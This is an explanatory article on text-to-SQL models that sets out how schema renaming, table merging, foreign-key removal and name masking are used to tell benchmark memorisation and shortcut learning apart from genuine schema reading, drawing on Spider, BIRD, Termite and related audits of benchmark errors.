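# Memorised schema patterns and reliance on the given schema in text-to-SQL models: what renaming, restructuring and denormalisation tests show

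## How the correct SQL query depends on the schema

Text-to-SQL is the task of translating a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. It lets people who cannot write SQL get answers from data such as a company's or a hospital's. Large language models now do most of this translation, and their scores on public benchmarks have risen quickly. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, a survey of the field by Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), gives 81.67% as the best published result on BIRD, one of the two standard benchmarks.

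The correct query for a question depends on the layout of the database, so text-to-SQL systems give the model a schema, a description of the database's tables, columns and keys, along with the question. A model with a high score may have worked the query out from the schema, or it may have seen many similar databases and questions in training and produced the query that usually goes with such a question, using little from the schema beyond the spelling of the names. Both kinds of model can score equally well on an ordinary benchmark, so researchers try to tell them apart by changing the schema and keeping the question the same. Some of these changes require a new query and others do not.

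### Tables, keys and joins

A relational database stores data in tables. Each row describes one thing, such as a patient or a blood test, and each column holds one property of it. *EvoSchema* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) takes an example from a hospital database in BIRD, with a table of patients and a table of laboratory results. The two tables look like this when cut down to a few columns and filled with invented rows.

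`patient`

| ID | SEX | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | F | lupus |
| 2 | M | Behcet |
| 3 | F | arthritis |

`laboratory`

| ID | Date | ALB | WBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1996-03-01 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| 1 | 1996-09-14 | 3.3 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 1996-04-20 | 4.2 | 6.1 |
| 3 | 1996-05-02 | 2.9 | 7.0 |

ALB is the level of albumin, a blood protein, and WBC is the white blood cell count. In `patient`, the ID column is the primary key, which means no two rows share a value, so each ID identifies one patient. In `laboratory`, the ID column is a foreign key, a column whose values refer to rows in another table. Patient 1 has had two tests, so the value 1 appears twice in that column.

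Now take the question "Which patients have had an albumin level below 3.5? Give their ID, sex and diagnosis." The albumin levels are in one table and the diagnoses in the other, so the query has to combine them:

```sql
SELECT DISTINCT p.ID, p.SEX, p.Diagnosis
FROM patient AS p
JOIN laboratory AS lab ON lab.ID = p.ID
WHERE lab.ALB < 3.5;
```

Here `p` and `lab` are short names for the two tables. The join pairs each patient with every laboratory row that has the same ID, which gives four combined rows. The WHERE clause removes the row for patient 2, whose albumin is 4.2. SELECT keeps the three requested columns, and DISTINCT removes the duplicate row produced by patient 1's two low results. The query returns two rows, for patients 1 and 3.

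### What the model receives and returns

Most systems write the schema as the SQL statements that would create the empty tables:

```sql
CREATE TABLE patient (
  ID integer PRIMARY KEY,
  SEX text,
  Diagnosis text
);
CREATE TABLE laboratory (
  ID integer,
  Date date,
  ALB real,
  WBC real,
  FOREIGN KEY (ID) REFERENCES patient(ID)
);
```

The model gets this text and the question, and returns a query as text, which the database then runs. Dave and colleagues write the task as choosing the most probable query given both inputs:

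$$\hat{Q} = \arg\max_{Q} \Pr(Q \mid q, S)$$

Here *q* is the question and *S* is the schema. Tests that alter the schema are in effect attempts to measure how much *S* contributes when *q* is fixed.

According to *A Survey on Employing Large Language Models for Text-to-SQL Tasks* (2024), the CREATE TABLE layout is attractive because it states each column's data type and the keys that connect the tables. *Cheaper, Better, Faster, Stronger* (2025) compares six layouts, and newer systems tend to add information to the bare CREATE TABLE statements. *SIRIUS-SQL* (2026), for instance, attaches a comment and some example values to the columns, partly because real column names can be opaque. In BIRD's financial database, the column that holds district names is called A2. These additions matter for any test that renames columns, because a model can use the sample values to identify a column whose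 name has changed. A column full of F's and M's is easy to recognise under almost any name. For very large databases, some setups leave the full schema out of the prompt. In *MEM-SQL* (2026), the model has to look up the parts it needs.

### Same question, different schema

Suppose the hospital renames some columns, so that ID becomes Patient_ID in both tables and SEX becomes Gender. The old query now fails with an error, because the database has no column called SEX. The correct query is:

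```sql
SELECT DISTINCT p.Patient_ID, p.Gender, p.Diagnosis
FROM patient AS p
JOIN laboratory AS lab ON lab.Patient_ID = p.Patient_ID
WHERE lab.ALB < 3.5;
```

Only the names differ, so a model could get this right by writing its usual query for such a question and filling in the schema's names.

Suppose instead that the hospital goes back to the original names but merges the two tables into one.

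`patient_laboratory`

| ID | SEX | Diagnosis | Date | ALB | WBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F | lupus | 1996-03-01 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| 1 | F | lupus | 1996-09-14 | 3.3 | 4.8 |
| 2 | M | Behcet | 1996-04-20 | 4.2 | 6.1 |
| 3 | F | arthritis | 1996-05-02 | 2.9 | 7.0 |

```sql
SELECT DISTINCT ID, SEX, Diagnosis
FROM patient_laboratory
WHERE ALB < 3.5;
```

When denormalisation merges the tables that a query joined, the correct query no longer needs the join. Changing the names in the old query is not enough because its structure must also change, and this can be seen only from the schema.

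Renaming SEX and merging the tables are both SQL-changing perturbations, which are deliberate changes to the schema that stop the reference query (the benchmark's accepted answer) from working. A SQL-preserving perturbation leaves the reference query correct. For example, if the hospital adds a table of appointments or renames the WBC column, which the question does not use, the original query still returns patients 1 and 3. A model that had memorised that query would still pass the test.

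A missing column makes a query fail, but other schema changes can make it return a wrong answer with no error message. For the question "How many patients are women?", counting the rows of `patient` where SEX is F gives the correct answer, 2, when the data is in two tables. The same count over the merged table `patient_laboratory` gives 3 because patient 1 has two rows, so the correct query there counts distinct IDs.

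*Exploring Schema Generalizability of Text-to-SQL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an even simpler example, the question "How many singers are there?" If the database has a table of singers, the query counts its rows. If it has only a table of songs with a singer column, the query counts the distinct values in that column. If it has a table of people with an identity column, the query counts the people whose identity is "singer". Whether "singer" corresponds to a table, a column or a cell value depends on the schema and can't be determined from the question alone.

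### Normal forms

In the merged table, patient 1's diagnosis appears twice. If a clerk corrects one row and misses the other, the database holds two conflicting diagnoses. Designers can avoid this through normalisation, which splits data into several tables so that each fact is stored in one place. The stages of normalisation are called normal forms.

First normal form requires each cell to hold a single value, so a list such as "3.1, 3.3" in one cell would break it. The merged table meets this requirement. But identifying one of its rows takes both an ID and a date, while sex and diagnosis depend on the ID alone. Second normal form rules out this kind of partial dependence, and moving sex and diagnosis into their own table restores the original pair. If the hospital also records each patient's ward and the ward's floor in the `patient` table, the floor depends on the patient only through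 the ward. Third normal form rules this out too, so wards and their floors go into a third table. Denormalisation reverses this process by merging tables so that queries need fewer joins.

Normalising a schema can increase the number of joins needed to answer a question. For example, "On which floors are the patients with albumin below 3.5?" needs no join in first normal form, one in second and two in third. In *Exploring Database Normalization Effects on SQL Generation*, Kohita (2025) describes the same progression with classes that belong to departments, which belong to divisions, and points out that each added join is another chance to choose the wrong table or the wrong path between tables.

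### Spider and BIRD

Researchers build most schema tests from two benchmarks. The older is Spider (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018). Eleven students wrote its 10,181 questions and 5,693 distinct queries for 200 databases, which average about five tables each. About 70 of the databases came from university courses, SQL tutorials, textbook examples and files found online. About 40 came from a website of sample data models, and the team built the other 90 from Wikipedia tables. The databases are small and tidy. The team also rewrote abbreviated column names, turning "stu_id" into "student id", so that unclear names would not make the task harder for models.

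*Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?* (Li, Hui and colleagues, 2023) introduced BIRD, a benchmark of 12,751 questions with their queries, over 95 databases that take up 33.4 gigabytes. The databases average 549,000 rows, against about 2,000 in Spider, and their values have the inconsistent formats of real data. Many questions also need a hint about what a value or a term means. When the benchmark appeared, GPT-4 with hints answered 54.89% of the test questions correctly, and people answered 92.96%.

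Both benchmarks use different databases for training and testing. Spider's team pooled its 200 databases with six from older datasets and gave 146 to training, 20 to development (the public set on which researchers check their systems) and 40 to testing. BIRD's split is 69, 11 and 15. The databases are separated because a model could score well on earlier benchmarks by learning a stock of query templates and choosing among them. Most of those benchmarks had a single database, and several paraphrases of the same question shared one query, so the same query could appear in both training and test data. With a new database at test time, the templates no longer contain the right tables and columns. Yu and colleagues expected that a model could then succeed only by understanding the question and the schema, "rather than just memorization".

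The researchers' results seemed to support this. They trained the same systems twice, once on a random split, where questions about the same database could appear in both the training and test sets, and once on the split by database. The accuracy of TypeSQL, the best system on the random split, fell from 33.0% to 8.2%. SQLNet's accuracy fell from 18.3% to 12.4%, and it was the best system on unseen databases.

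The argument is sound for names, because a model that writes the correct column names for a database it has never seen must have taken them from the schema. It is weaker for the form of the query, because Li, Chen and colleagues found that a model can often guess much of that form from the wording of the question. The argument also assumes that the test databases are new to the model. That was a fair assumption for systems trained in 2018 on Spider's own training set, but it is doubtful for a large language model trained on much of the public web. The BIRD team recognised this risk and kept its 15 test databases hidden. The other 80 came from open sources, chiefly the data science site Kaggle and a public repository in Prague. Jin and colleagues (2026) note in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* that researchers run their own evaluations on the development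 set because they cannot access the test set. EvoSchema also starts from BIRD's public training and development data.

### Scoring a query

Two measures recur in almost every schema test. Execution accuracy runs the model's query and the reference query on the benchmark's database and compares what they return. With $V_n$ for the reference result on question *n* and $\hat{V}_n$ for the model's, it is the share of the *N* questions on which the two agree:

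$$\mathrm{EX} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(V_n = \hat{V}_n)$$

Exact match accuracy compares the two queries clause by clause, without running them, and counts the model's query as correct only if every clause matches. Spider's version treats each clause as a set, so column order does not matter, and it ignores constants such as the 3.5 in the albumin question.

Execution accuracy can pass a wrong query. If a model had written `ALB < 4` in place of `ALB < 3.5`, it would still have returned patients 1 and 3, because no one in the example has a level between the two. Exact match accuracy can fail a correct query. A model might first collect the IDs with low albumin and then look those patients up:

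```sql
SELECT ID, SEX, Diagnosis FROM patient
WHERE ID IN (SELECT ID FROM laboratory WHERE ALB < 3.5);
```

This returns the right answer on any set of rows, yet its clauses do not match the reference.

Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, measured both kinds of error on 21 systems submitted to Spider. For each question they generated a set of databases, 42 on average, chosen so that near misses of the reference query (a changed constant, a dropped condition) would give a different result on at least one of them. Against this stricter check, exact match wrongly rejected 2.6% of queries on average and 8.1% for the worst-hit system. Execution on Spider's single database wrongly accepted 6.5% on average. They also found that Spider's official exact match script accidentally skipped the join conditions, so a query that joined two tables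 on the wrong columns could count as a match. The script's scores are therefore an unreliable test of whether models follow foreign keys.

Some of BIRD's reference queries are wrong. *SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) searches for a small database on which the model's query and the reference query disagree. Under this test, the accuracy of ten systems dropped by 11.3% to 14.2%, but the reference was often the query at fault. One question about the same hospital database asks for the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. A mistake in the reference query's condition includes patients it should leave out, and none of the ten systems reproduced that mistake. Jin and colleagues reviewed 498 examples from BIRD's development set with SQL experts and found errors in 52.8% of them.

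Absolute scores on BIRD are therefore rough. A schema test depends on them less than a leaderboard does, because it compares the same model's scores before and after the schema changes, and a faulty reference query will often lower both scores equally. The choice of measure can matter more. Zhong and colleagues list queries that join a second table unnecessarily as one of the most common types of correct query that exact match rejected. Execution accuracy accepts such a query whenever the extra table doesn't change the result, so a model that routinely joins extra tables can score higher on execution accuracy than on exact match.

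## What memorisation means here, and what a schema test can prove

A model's score can drop after a schema change because the model had memorised the benchmark, because it relied on a general habit that the change disrupted, or because it read the new schema but was less able to use it than the old one. Each cause needs a different fix, so we need evidence that distinguishes between them.

### Four explanations

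A model may recall a particular database. If its training data included BIRD's files, it can write out the reference query for the albumin question, including the table names, without using the schema in the prompt. This is memorisation in the ordinary sense, and contamination makes it possible. Models can store a schema. *Schema on the Inside* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model that learned a database's schema from 15,000 examples written for that purpose, plus 80,000 ordinary questions shown with the schema. It then reached over 98% execution accuracy when the prompt contained only an ID for the database. Without the 15,000 examples, accuracy was 87.2%.

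That model was deliberately trained on a benchmark far more heavily than happens in ordinary training, but models also recall benchmarks without such training. *LuthorSQL* (Memon, Jhaveri and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5, a large model from Anthropic, a question and the name of the database, but no schema. On four public test sets, the model answered 79% to 95% of the questions correctly and reproduced 48% to 92% of the reference queries word for word.

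A model may instead have learned templates that connect the wording of a question to a form of query. For example, "How many singers are there?" usually goes with counting the rows of a table called something like `singer`, whatever the database. A model that has learned enough templates needs the schema only for table and column names. It can do well on databases it has never seen, so keeping training and test databases separate, as Spider and BIRD do, does not rule out this explanation.

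Some habits come from the layout of the training inputs. If every training prompt shows only the tables that the answer needs, the rule "use every table in the prompt" never fails in training. Zhang and colleagues hypothesise that this is why some of their models joined tables the question did not require.

Finally, the model may work from the schema and still make mistakes, such as picking the wrong one of two similar columns or joining four tables incorrectly. These errors come from weak skill at schema linking and joins, not from memorisation.

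A model that can recite most of a benchmark may still read the schema when it has one. Memon and colleagues measured how much Opus 5.5 could recall, then tested whether it depended on that recall. They had a different model reword the questions for eight BIRD databases and rename every table and column, so that no new name shared a word of three or more letters with the old one. Opus now had a tool for running queries, and it answered 72.88% of 177 questions correctly on the renamed databases and 72.32% on the originals, a difference of one question. It also correctly answered 97.36% of 227 new questions about databases built from data published after its training ended.

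Three things weaken these two results somewhat. In the renaming test, Opus also received candidate queries from a smaller model, translated into the new names, which may have supplied some of its correct answers. The new questions often mention columns or codes by name, which makes them easier than BIRD's. Memon and colleagues also point out that renaming blocks word-for-word recall, but a model can still recall a query's structure and fill in the new names.

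### Shortcuts

Recall, templates and layout habits are all shortcuts. The term comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging test conditions. One of its examples is a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token on the scan, and to combine this with how common pneumonia was there.

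Geirhos and colleagues explain the idea with a toy task in which a network sorts pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars are always in the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network could sort them by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or by position. An ordinary test set has the same regularities as the training set, so all three rules work on it. When they moved the shapes around, a simple network dropped to chance because it had learned position.

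Text-to-SQL benchmarks can have the same problem. The same eleven students wrote Spider's training and test questions, so phrasing can play the same role as position in the toy task, even when the test databases are new to the model.

Recalling stored queries fits the definition of a shortcut less neatly. Geirhos and colleagues distinguish shortcuts from overfitting, where a rule works on the training examples but fails on new ones from the same source. Such recall is overfitting. With contamination, however, the test questions are also training examples, so an overfitted model passes.

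They advise against crediting a model with a high-level ability if a shortcut is enough to explain what it did, a rule adapted from Morgan's Canon in animal psychology. This is a good reason to doubt that a high score comes from reading the schema, but it can't show that a shortcut produced any given answer. They also suggest trying baselines that lack the information the task is supposed to need, such as a system that answers questions about a film without seeing it. Giving Opus no schema is a test of this type.

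Geirhos and colleagues set three conditions for a good test of generalisation. The test data must differ clearly from the training data, the test must have a well-defined intended solution, and most current models must struggle with it. A schema perturbation easily meets the first condition. Whether it meets the second depends on how carefully someone rewrote the reference query. Requiring models to struggle is risky in this field, because a researcher who keeps only the changes that models fail on will also tend to keep those with garbled names and broken reference queries.

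### What each explanation predicts

The four explanations predict different results when the schema changes. The table gives the results expected from a model that relies on only one of them, where the layout habit is "use every table shown".

| Test | Recall of the database | Question templates | Layout habit | Reading with limited skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information removed | Score holds; queries contain names that are not in the prompt | Form of the query stays right; missing names are guesses | Queries use whatever tables remain | Score falls where the query needed the missing part |
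| Names changed | Score falls; queries contain the old names | Little change if the new names still resemble words in the question | No change | Small fall, larger if the new names are vague |
| Irrelevant tables added | Little change | Little change | Large fall, with needless joins | Some fall, since there are more tables to confuse |
| Tables merged | Score falls; queries join tables that no longer exist | Score falls; queries keep a join they no longer need | Little change: one table in the prompt, one in the answer | Little change or a gain, except where repeated rows cause miscounts |
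| Unseen databases | Large fall | Little change if the wording is familiar | Little change if the prompt has the training layout | Same score as on other databases of equal difficulty |

No single test separates all four strategies. Renaming distinguishes recall from templates, but a model with a layout habit passes it, as does a model that reads the schema correctly. Merging the hospital's two tables exposes recall and templates, but a model that always uses every table will still get the merged version right. Adding irrelevant tables exposes that model but not the others. A researcher therefore needs to run several tests on the same model, and even then the predictions are less clear for a model that mixes strategies. For example, a model that recalls the structure of a query and takes the names from the prompt will behave like one that uses templates until it is tested on an unseen database.

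The failed queries are often better evidence of memorisation than the score. If a researcher renames the columns of BIRD's financial database and the model still uses the original name A2 for the district names, it has seen that database before, because nobody would guess that name. Writing SEX for a column now called Gender is weaker evidence, since SEX is an obvious guess.

### The argument from a falling score

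The usual argument from a schema test has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The changed item is no harder than the original for a system that reads the schema.
2. The new reference query is correct, and the question is still clear.
3. The model's score falls.
4. Therefore its earlier success did not come from reading the schema.

Stated like this, the conclusion is too strong even if all three premises hold, because a score is an average over many questions. Suppose a model answers a share *r* of the questions by reading, with accuracy *p* before the change and *p′* after it, and answers the rest by a shortcut, with accuracies *s* and *s′*. The fall in its overall accuracy *A* is

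$$A - A' = r(p - p') + (1 - r)(s - s')$$

If the change makes the task no harder for a reader, *p* and *p′* are equal and only the shortcut part contributes to the fall. The fall then can't exceed 1 − *r*, so a fall of 25 points means that the model used a shortcut on at least a quarter of the questions. It may have used one on many more, because some shortcuts still work after the change.

This reasoning fails if the change does make reading harder. Suppose a model reads every schema and gets each join right nine times in ten. With one join per query, it scores 90%. If splitting the tables turns one join into three, its score falls to about 73%, even though it uses no shortcut.

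The number of tables alone does not show whether the new schema is harder to read. In *Analysis of Competing Data Structures*, Bowen, O'Farrell and Rohde (2004) gave 46 students with SQL training the same 14 requests for information. Half the students queried one database, and half queried another that held equivalent data in more tables because separate tables replaced optional columns. The students with more tables made fewer errors overall. The journal version, Bowen, O'Farrell and Rohde (2008), reports that these students made fewer mistakes in choosing columns and filtering rows but more in joins. Kohita similarly found, across eight language models, that the better level of normalisation depended on the type of query.

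*The Effects of Database Complexity on SQL Query Formulation* (2020) reports that as the database became more complex, students succeeded less often and their queries contained more unnecessary complications. Such complications in a model's query therefore don't prove that it learned a habit from the prompt layout, since people produce them too.

Names matter as well. Li and colleagues generated new schemas for Spider by rule, which gave some tables long, redundant names made by joining two old ones. Two systems based on the T5 language model lost 10 and 11 points on changes that left the reference query correct. Li and colleagues examined the errors and attributed them to the awkward names. A person would also find such names irritating, but probably less of an obstacle.

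Reading the schema isn't always enough to answer the question, either. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (2026) cites a human accuracy on BIRD of 72.37% with the schema but without the hints that come with the questions, and 92.96% with both. A perturbation that removes a column description or replaces a clear name with a vague one takes away information that a careful reader was using.

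When a test changes the schema, the reference query may have to be rewritten, and the new version may be wrong. Renamed columns are easy to handle, because a program can replace the name throughout. Memon and colleagues ran each of their rewritten queries and kept only those that returned the original result. Restructuring is more error-prone. When Li and colleagues compared results before and after restructuring, about 90% of their rewritten pairs agreed. The other 10% could explain a drop of several points in a parser's score, but not the 25 points that the two best parsers lost when the change required a new query.

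A schema change can also make a clear question ambiguous. BIRD's hospital database has a Diagnosis column in the table of patients and another in a table of examinations, so a question about "the doctor's diagnosis" could mean either. Adding a plausible new table to a schema can create more cases like this, and a model that picks the other reasonable column will be marked wrong.

Execution accuracy depends on the rows in the test database. *ParSEval* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two queries that count the schools in a county, one by counting names and the other by counting school codes. The results differ if a school has no name, because SQL's COUNT skips empty cells. Merging tables can easily create empty cells, since a patient with no laboratory tests still needs a row. If the test database contains no such patient, wrong queries will pass and the measured fall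 in accuracy after the merge will be too small.

**Could poor schema reading explain the fall?** The best safeguard is a schema change that should leave the model's task as easy or make it easier. Removing a join is a good candidate, subject to the caveat about repeated rows. Making the same change to databases the model cannot have seen also helps. If the score falls as much there, recall of a particular database is not the cause. *SPENCE* (Safarzadeh, Patel and colleagues, 2026) summarises a comparison by Ranaldi and colleagues that uses unseen databases in this way, testing GPT-3.5 on Spider and on a new dataset.

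Safarzadeh and colleagues infer contamination from how a model's accuracy falls as they reword the question and hold the schema fixed. They define a contaminated model as one that is unusually stable under small rewordings but degrades sharply under large ones, whereas a general weakness would affect all the questions more evenly. GPT-5 wrote ten rewordings of each question, and the team ranked these by how far their grammatical structure was from the original's. All six models they tested lost at least ten points on the most distant rewordings of Spider questions, but scores on BIRD hardly changed. In a sample of 100 Spider questions, human judges found over 85% of the rewordings equivalent to the original, with no trend by distance, so changes in meaning probably didn't cause the drop.

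Safarzadeh and colleagues attribute the contrast to age, since Spider had been public for almost five years when BIRD appeared. That is plausible, but the two benchmarks differ in many other ways, and accuracy on BIRD starts lower, which leaves less room for a drop. The conclusion also applies only to the models they tested, such as Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o mini. Opus 5.5, a leading model of late 2026, reproduced 58.4% of the reference queries in a 500-question subset of BIRD's development set without seeing a schema, so BIRD is not clean for that model, though it may have been fairly clean for models of 2024 and 2025.

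### When the score does not fall

An unchanged score after a SQL-preserving perturbation is very little evidence that the model reads the schema, because a model that recalls the old query or fills in a template also passes. Of the three shortcuts, this test would reveal only the habit of using every table.

Li and colleagues tested both kinds of change on the same two parsers, RAT-SQL and LGESQL. When the schema change did not require a different query, exact match accuracy fell by two to three points from about 70%. When it did, accuracy fell by the 25 points mentioned above. The SQL-preserving test alone would have made these parsers look robust. Li and colleagues concluded that the parsers derived the query's structure from the question and used the schema mainly to supply names.

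A steady score after a perturbation that changes the SQL is better evidence, but how much better depends on what had to change. After renaming, the model must copy the new names, so a steady score shows that it uses the schema for names. After a merge or a split, it must also write a query with a different structure, and the old query no longer helps. The layout habit can still produce a pass on merged tables, so the result is more convincing if the prompt also contains tables that the answer doesn't need.

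### Errors in the benchmarks

Errors in the underlying benchmark carry over to all of these tests. Jin, Zhu and two colleagues, whose audit found errors in 52.8% of the BIRD examples they reviewed, also audited Spider 2.0-Snow, a successor to Spider with much larger databases (812 columns on average) and much longer queries. Reference queries are public for 121 of its 547 questions, and the team found errors in 76 of those (62.8%). A shorter account, *Text-to-SQL Benchmarks are Broken* by Jin, Choi and colleagues, gives 66.1% because it covers an earlier release of the questions.

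In the audit, an AI agent first queried each database to test the reference query piece by piece and wrote a report. Two of the researchers then independently checked every example the agent flagged, and all four discussed the disagreements. Finally, the researchers looked for the same mistakes elsewhere in each database and added errors found by an earlier audit. In BIRD, 152 of the 263 faulty examples involved a misunderstanding of the data or the schema. For instance, in a database of Californian schools, the annotators had marked the column that separates schools from school districts as not useful, and several reference queries about schools left it out.

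The headline rates include ambiguous questions and mistaken hints, so they do not mean that over half of the reference queries are wrong. Of the 263 faulty BIRD examples, 78 had an ambiguous question, some along with other errors. In a separate random sample of 100 development questions, the team corrected 48, and 41 of those needed a new query.

They then re-scored 16 open-source systems on the 100 questions before and after correction. Relative changes in accuracy ranged from a 7% loss to a 31% gain. One system, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% and moved from seventh place to joint first, while others dropped by as many as nine places. The ranking on the uncorrected sample had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full development set, but only 0.32 with the ranking on the corrected sample. One hundred questions is a small sample, and the researchers revised the examples until their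 own AI agent agreed with them, which could favour systems that interpret questions the way the agent does. Still, the changes are as large as many of the differences reported in schema tests.

Errors in reference queries often cancel out in a schema test, but not when the model makes the same mistake as the annotators. Jin and colleagues found four examples where the reference query and the query from a system called OpenSearch-SQL both left out a DISTINCT that the count needed, so the system's wrong queries were marked correct. A model can match an error like this by coincidence, since leaving out DISTINCT is a common mistake, or because it has memorised the reference query.

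Memon and colleagues found a possible sign of recall in 83 development questions whose reference answers changed when the BIRD team published corrections in 2025. Opus 5.5 matched the old answer on 39 and the new one on 26. Their own small model matched the old answer on 15 and the new one on 24. None of these differences is statistically significant.

Restructuring can also turn a missing DISTINCT that was harmless in the original schema into an error. If a program adapts the query that counts women in the hospital database to the merged table by changing only the table name, the new reference query counts patient 1 twice. A model that correctly counts distinct IDs is then marked wrong, while one that changes only the table name is marked correct. Before treating a fall of a few points as evidence of memorisation, someone has to check the reference queries for the questions where the model's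 result changed between correct and incorrect.

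## Tests that take schema information away

When a model writes a correct query even though the prompt omits part of the schema that the query needs, it may remember the database from training, or it may have guessed the missing part, which is easy with a column called SEX. The result is weak evidence of memorisation without an estimate of how often guessing works. Researchers can estimate this by running the same test on databases the model cannot have seen, or by replacing the real names with codes that nobody could guess.

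### Termite and the masked column names

In *Investigating the Impact of Data Contamination of Large Language Models in Text-to-SQL*, Ranaldi, Ruzzetti and colleagues (2024) tested whether the training data of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model already old by late 2026, had included Spider's development set, which has 20 databases and just over 1,000 questions. Since OpenAI discloses little about its training data, they created a second dataset, Termite, with 10 unseen databases and 202 questions. They wrote the databases by hand and distribute the files encrypted, together with the key, so that search engines cannot index them.

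The comparison is fair only if the two datasets are equally hard. Termite is close to Spider in tables per database (4.0 against 4.2), columns per table (5.56 against 5.46) and the share of abbreviated column names (12% against 10%). Ten people who knew SQL also answered 20 questions from each dataset by picking the right query from three options. They averaged 91% on Spider and 94% on Termite. This is some evidence that the datasets are equally hard, but picking a query is easier than writing one, and only a large difference in difficulty would show up in scores this high.

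The first experiment masked a quarter of the column names in each table, deleted the sample rows, and asked GPT-3.5 to restore the names. Counting only exact matches, it restored an average of 33.42% of them on Spider and 13.21% on Termite. A model can guess some names on any database, because a table of singers, for example, probably has a column called `name`. The Termite result is an estimate of the share that can be guessed this way.

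GPT-3.5's results varied widely between databases. It restored every masked name in two Spider databases and none in six others. Without the two perfect scores, its Spider average drops to about 25%. On Termite, its best result for any database was 44%, and it restored no names in six of the ten databases. GPT-3.5 therefore seems to have had good information about some Spider schemas and very little about others.

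Language may explain part of the gap. Termite's databases have names such as `farmacia` and `voli` (flights). *Termite Italian Text-to-SQL*, a later paper by Ranaldi, Ruzzetti and colleagues, describes the databases as originally hand-crafted in Italian, partly from student designs. One has a column named `ora_inizio` (start time). If the column names in the masking test were also in Italian, as the database names suggest, they were harder to guess exactly than Spider's, and 13% is too low a baseline for English names.

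A model can also have memorised a schema without having memorised the benchmark's answers. Many of Spider's databases came from public material, so GPT-3.5 could have learned their column names there without seeing Spider's questions or reference queries.

### Deleting foreign keys and sample rows

Ranaldi and colleagues then tested whether this prior knowledge raised GPT-3.5's scores. The prompt contained the CREATE TABLE statements and some sample rows for each table. GPT-3.5 first described the database in its own words and then translated one question into SQL. The team checked each query on the generated test databases of Zhong and colleagues, which catch more wrong queries than a single database does.

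Adversarial table disconnection repeats the tests with less information. It deletes the foreign keys, so the hospital schema would lose the line `FOREIGN KEY (ID) REFERENCES patient(ID)`. It also deletes the sample rows, because matching values in two columns would reveal the link, but it keeps the column names. If GPT-3.5 had memorised how Spider's tables connect, its accuracy should fall little on Spider and more on Termite. The table gives the average accuracy across databases, in percent, at Spider's four difficulty levels.

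| Difficulty | Spider, full prompt | Spider, reduced | Change | Termite, full prompt | Termite, reduced | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90.1 | 91.1 | +1.0 | 74.0 | 62.0 | −12.0 |
| Medium | 77.2 | 72.7 | −4.5 | 67.1 | 63.7 | −3.4 |
| Hard | 48.8 | 48.7 | −0.1 | 28.3 | 22.7 | −5.7 |
| Extra hard | 30.9 | 29.0 | −2.0 | 31.1 | 29.0 | −2.2 |

Ranaldi and colleagues conclude that memorisation plays a crucial role in GPT-3.5's performance, because its performance fell more on the new data. They rely most on the results for the hard questions, which need the most joins. The table supports their conclusion less strongly than they suggest.

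The largest fall is on Termite's easy questions, which use only one table. A query on one table doesn't need a foreign key, so disconnecting the tables can't have caused this fall. On medium questions, where joins begin, the fall is larger on Spider than on Termite, contrary to the prediction. On extra hard questions, it is about the same on both.

The numbers behind these averages are also small. Termite has about five questions per level in each database, and the 12-point fall on easy questions comes from about six questions in four databases. Six losses and no gains would be fairly unlikely by chance alone (about 3%), but this is the largest of eight changes in the table, and gains and losses that cancelled out within a database don't show in its score. The evidence for a fall on Termite's hard questions is even weaker. Accuracy fell from 67% to 0% on one database and from 40% to 0% on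 another, but rose from 0% to 50% on a third and stayed the same on the other seven. On Spider, two databases account for about 4 of the 4.5 points lost on medium questions.

The missing sample rows could still have caused the fall on easy questions. Many simple questions filter on a value, and a sample row shows whether the database writes "F" or "female". GPT-3.5 may have remembered such details for Spider, or Spider's values may have been easier to guess. Deleting the foreign keys and the rows in separate runs would have shown which deletion mattered.

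The scores with the full prompt are more informative. GPT-3.5 scored 16 points lower on Termite than on Spider for easy questions, 10 points lower for medium ones and 20 points lower for hard ones. Contamination would produce these gaps, but so would Italian names or a small difference in difficulty. On extra hard questions the scores were almost equal, at 31%. Remembering Spider's reference queries should have helped most on these questions, because their long queries are the hardest to work out, so the pattern looks more like familiarity with the databases than recall of the answers.

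Memon and colleagues found word-for-word recall in Claude Opus 5.5, which is much stronger evidence of contamination because a model is very unlikely to guess a long query with the same aliases and order of conditions.

### Hiding the names from newer models

A model without the schema can still do well when table and column names follow a convention. Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how well in *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?*, using an agent, a model that works in steps and calls tools. The agent can read the terms in a semantic layer, a catalogue of business terms placed between the user and the tables, but not the names of the tables and columns behind them. It sees those names only in the output of a tool that translates terms into SQL. In one condition, the team removed this tool and told the agent to infer the names.

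On 135 tasks from Spider 2.0-Lite, a benchmark with larger and more realistic databases than Spider, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 80.0% with the tool and 76.8% without it. The team then replaced every table and column name with a code such as `c_06e4c` and left the data and the business terms unchanged. Without the tool, Gemini's success rate fell to 22.2%. Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open model, fell from 51.6% to 14.8%.

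The codes themselves did little harm. When the agent could look up the column behind each term, Gemini solved 87.4% of the tasks with coded names and 88.4% with real ones. The remaining 22.2% came from a leak, because some descriptions in the semantic layer contained sample queries with the new codes. On the 24 tasks without a leak, each model failed all 72 attempts.

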